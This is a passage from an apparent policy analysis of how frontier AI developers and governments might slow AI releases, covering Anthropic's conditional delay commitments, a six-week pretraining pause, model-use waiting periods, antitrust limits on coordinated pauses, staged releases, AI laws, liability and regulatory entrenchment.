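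Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the results were a weak argument for others to act. Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. One company alone might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It says this had not yet happened.

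Under the policy, Anthropic still promises delays in some situations. The first two rows of the table apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff or have doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
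| All competitors at that level have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No specific promise, though it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy does not cover |

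Anthropic promises to wait when it would lose little by waiting, but promises much less when a careless rival is close behind and the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The case for a conditional promise is that a stricter one would protect nobody if the company broke it under pressure, and that a conditional one can persuade rivals to be careful too. But rivals have to be able to check one another's safety, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to tell which situation it is in.

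The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, to have outsiders review the report. These reports may reveal that the company has weakened its safeguards, but they do not require it to delay a launch.

### Slowing down voluntarily

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development. Its 1,386 signatories write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that OpenAI helped shape the wording.

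In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each developer give outside evaluators about the same access as its employees, so that the evaluators can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In November, OpenAI announced its own program with four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

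Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing evaluators inside the companies could make pacing easier to sustain. It may also give the evaluators more time to test, because they can start before a model is finished. Neither program requires the company to delay a release if the evaluators find a problem.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Amodei says that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

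The earlier rough estimates from OpenRouter's data suggest that a developer with 27% of the market would lose about 22% of its share if it released every model six weeks late. If all developers of closed models did the same, each would lose only about 6 to 12% of its share, to open-weight models and other alternatives. An agreement among them would therefore prevent about half to three-quarters of the loss. Anthropic's actual loss could be much smaller, since it has delayed only one model and may recover some of the time later in development.

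The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that the delay will slow progress much. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later in the group's model, but thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers continue their other work during the delay.

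But that estimate concerns when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how safe the next model will be. If Anthropic's security staff use the pause well, they gain six weeks of work before training starts. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company would have paused between models then anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out without seeing its earlier schedule.

Amodei also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The wait is meant to stop AI from building its own successors faster than people can check them. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Two analyses estimate how much such waits would delay future milestones.

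| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About two weeks | About four weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About two months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The final column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so the similar results do not independently confirm each other. The waits have a limited effect in that model because researchers can keep using their best existing AI system, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the 14-day promise as hopelessly inadequate.

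The waiting period applies to research inside the company, so Anthropic can still sell the model during those 14 days. A developer under such a rule loses no research time by testing the model during the waiting period, although it may still lose sales.

### Whether rivals may agree to wait

Antitrust law may forbid AI labs from agreeing to pause together, the agreement under which each lab would lose least by waiting. US courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against their harm to competition. But courts usually condemn an agreement to limit output without considering the reasons for it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a coordinated pause looks like such an agreement, because competitors promise one another not to develop or release products.

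A company that pauses on its own breaks no such rule. Felstead considers a middle course in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests the models and decides when everyone must pause. This would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. The features that make a pause reliable, such as verification and penalties for breaking it, are also good evidence that the companies made an agreement.

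A court might not accept safety as an excuse. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevented a catastrophe, since the victims would mostly be outsiders. Even so, a company's lawyers may not want to risk years of litigation and triple damages.

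Subscribers to the main chatbots have already sued over an alleged agreement to slow progress. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they filed the case on 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay. They argue that the companies' leaders reached the agreement when they publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals, and that slower progress would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

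Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies did not need to wait for a waiver before starting work. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption.

The subscribers have a point, since companies could use safety as an excuse to release fewer products and keep prices high. An exemption would be less open to abuse if it covered only exchanges of test methods and failures, which need not limit anyone's output. These exchanges would lower a follower's starting risk and make each week of testing more useful, but they would not reduce what companies lose by delaying. Reducing that loss requires companies to coordinate when they train or release models. Felstead argues that the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers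 to stop at certain danger levels, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

### Tests and staged releases that governments require

In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that this was the government's first such request to an American developer before a launch. Altman told staff that officials would at first be "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of talks with two White House offices about cybersecurity.

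A staged release can reduce the cost of delay by letting a developer start selling before it finishes testing. In the earlier illustration, the hurried leader tests for 1.1 weeks and launches at a 22% risk. If trusted partners provided 40% of the launch's value from the first day and caused no failures themselves, only the other 60% would shrink while the firm tested. The firm would then wait about 3.3 weeks before the general launch, and the risk would fall to about 11%.

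Early access can also help defenders find and fix flaws in their software, if they get enough time. In Commey's model, a head start is useful only if defenders finish before both the public release and the day attackers find a substitute. Suppose defenders need two months on average, and attackers take almost 13 months on average to find a substitute, based on the illustrative rate given earlier. A four-week head start then gives a defender about a 36% chance of finishing in time, and a twelve-week head start gives a 69% chance.

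The request to OpenAI was not a general rule. When a government asks only one developer to wait, a rival with a similar model can take that developer's customers. Leading developers are the most likely to receive such requests because their models reach new levels of danger first. A follower that releases the weights of a similar model a few months later cannot limit who uses it.

Laws apply more evenly. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses one. The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but their main duties cover only developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

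| Law | Main duties before launch | Can officials stop a launch? | Foreign developers | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks | Yes, the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Yes, if they offer the model in the EU | Yes, if they pose a systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and, by launch day, a summary of the risk assessment | No | No exemption, but hard to enforce abroad | Yes |
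| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | No | No exemption, but hard to enforce abroad | Yes |

Developers that follow the EU's code of practice send the EU's AI Office a report on a new model's risks, normally by the time of launch. They also bring in independent evaluators, unless they cannot find suitable ones or the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed the process. A developer usually knows enough to compare a new model only with its own earlier ones, so the second exception helps established companies more than new followers.

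California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which makes it harder to quietly drop a promised test when a rival launches. But the companies write the frameworks and can change them if they publish the new version with their reasons. A developer that uses a competitor clause in its framework is still following the framework, and so complies with this requirement. New York's legislature first passed a bill that would have banned releases posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version negotiated with the governor dropped that ban.

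The fines are small compared with the cost of delay. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, less than one day's revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover. The EU can fine a large developer up to 3% of its yearly revenue, or about 11 days' worth. By the earlier estimates, a four-week delay costs a developer three and a half to four weeks of a typical frontier model's initial revenue. A developer that earned most of its money from one new model could therefore lose less money by skipping the tests and paying the fine. The EU can also withdraw a model, which is a stronger threat than the fines.

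By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to drug regulation because it would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

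Under an approval rule, rushing tests would no longer guarantee an earlier launch, because the regulator could reject them. Followers might benefit from the regulator's experience, as later makers of medical devices did. But the rule would protect the public only if the regulator asked for useful tests, and AI tests go out of date quickly. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models help people do dangerous biological work, and found more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

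Testing too often can also make tests worse. Anthropic originally required a full assessment after every three months of improvements to a model. In 2024 it extended this to six months because, it said, the shorter interval had led staff to focus on frequent tests instead of more thorough ones.

Open-weight models from abroad are the hardest to control. A US approval rule could stop companies from selling a foreign model in the United States, but people could still download its weights from a foreign website. American developers also fear that compulsory tests would let Chinese rivals catch up. The best open-weight models were about four and a half months behind the frontier in May 2026, so a four-week test before every launch would cut that lead by about a fifth. The delay would not accumulate, because each model would launch only four weeks later than it would have without the test. The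 lead would shrink by less if foreign followers depend on distilling American models, because they would also have to wait for each launch.

### Changing what a hurried launch costs

Liability makes developers pay for more of the harm they cause. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not protect them from lawsuits.

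In the illustration, if the hurried leader's own loss from a failure rose from 1,000 to about 2,700, it would test for 5.4 weeks, the same as a leader with no close rival. But a company cannot pay more than it has. If a failure would do 50,000 of damage, a firm that had to pay all of it would test for about 18 weeks and launch with about a 0.1% risk of failure. A firm that would go bankrupt after losing 3,000 would test for only about six weeks and launch with about a 5% risk. Liability therefore works worst for the largest disasters, unless developers have to buy insurance or set money aside in advance.

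Liability also tends to have little effect on followers with few assets and on developers that a court cannot reach, such as a foreign company that published its model's weights. In lawsuits about reasonable care, courts look at what other companies do, so if every developer tests for a week, a week may look reasonable. But courts can reject an industry's usual practice as inadequate. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, even though most of the industry had not adopted them.

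Disclosing incidents can make failures more damaging for a developer and help its followers avoid them, but only if the right people see the report. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state agency, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York will allow 72 hours. Regulators can use these reports to investigate a company, but if the reports are confidential, rivals cannot learn from them and customers cannot punish the company for failures they don't know about.

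A better rule might require the developer to give the regulator full details at once, and the regulator to publish the technical cause after the developer has fixed the problem. Followers abroad could also learn from the published cause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomes steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Publication may also encourage companies to hide problems or avoid looking for them, so a developer that reports a fault it found itself should face a smaller penalty than one that concealed it.

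Protection against distillation has a less predictable effect. It can slow a follower's next model, so the leader loses a smaller share of the launch's value each week it waits. But it also makes the leader's product more valuable, so the leader has more to lose by waiting. Suppose the value of the launch rises by 20%. If the hurried leader still loses 7% of that value each week, its best testing time falls from 1.1 weeks to 0.3, and the risk at launch rises to about 27%. If the weekly loss also drops to 5%, the leader tests for 1.6 weeks and the risk falls to about 18%.

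Governments may have a stronger safety reason to limit distillation because a copied model can lack the original's safeguards. In Commey's model, attackers can get a substitute in several ways, including distillation, theft, leaks and foreign releases. If distillation accounted for half of the illustrative rate at which sophisticated attackers get substitutes, blocking it would raise their average wait from just over one year to just over two. Defenders who relied on distillation would also wait longer.

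### Whether common rules entrench the leaders

Many critics suspect that leading developers want regulation because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article, argues that stricter rules would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. According to Fortune (2026), the technology investor David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers.

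Amodei replied that the effect depends on what the regulation contains, and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". President Trump's complaint was nearly the opposite of the critics'. He questioned why the companies would ask for rules that could bankrupt them.

The entrenchment argument is strongest for costs that do not depend on a company's size. If testing each model costs $20 million, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while one with $200 million spends 10%. A waiting period that applies only to the most capable models has the opposite effect, because it slows the leaders and lets followers catch up. Monitoring costs that rise with computing power fall between these two cases.

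Exempting small companies, as California and New York do for their main duties, reduces the burden on followers. But a follower with little revenue can release a model almost as dangerous as the leader's, and the exemption covers the company least able to afford careful testing. A rule based on what a model can do would cover these followers too. To keep it affordable, the government could pay for some of the tests or let small developers use its evaluators and equipment. Anthropic also suggests that one safety analysis could cover a broad category of models, so developers would not need a new one for every release.

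Compulsory testing does not necessarily keep followers out of a market. In the newer drug classes, competitors soon followed the first drug, even though they had to pass the same trials. But most of those competitors were drug companies that could pay for trials, and a start-up competing with OpenAI might not be able to pay for compulsory safety tests.

Rules that reduced the number of developers could improve safety in one respect, since models of the AI race often predict less haste with fewer competitors. But that would be a poor reason to accept entrenchment, because even a firm with no close rival tests too little if it pays for only part of the harm it causes. Regulators would still need to require testing or impose full liability on a protected leader.
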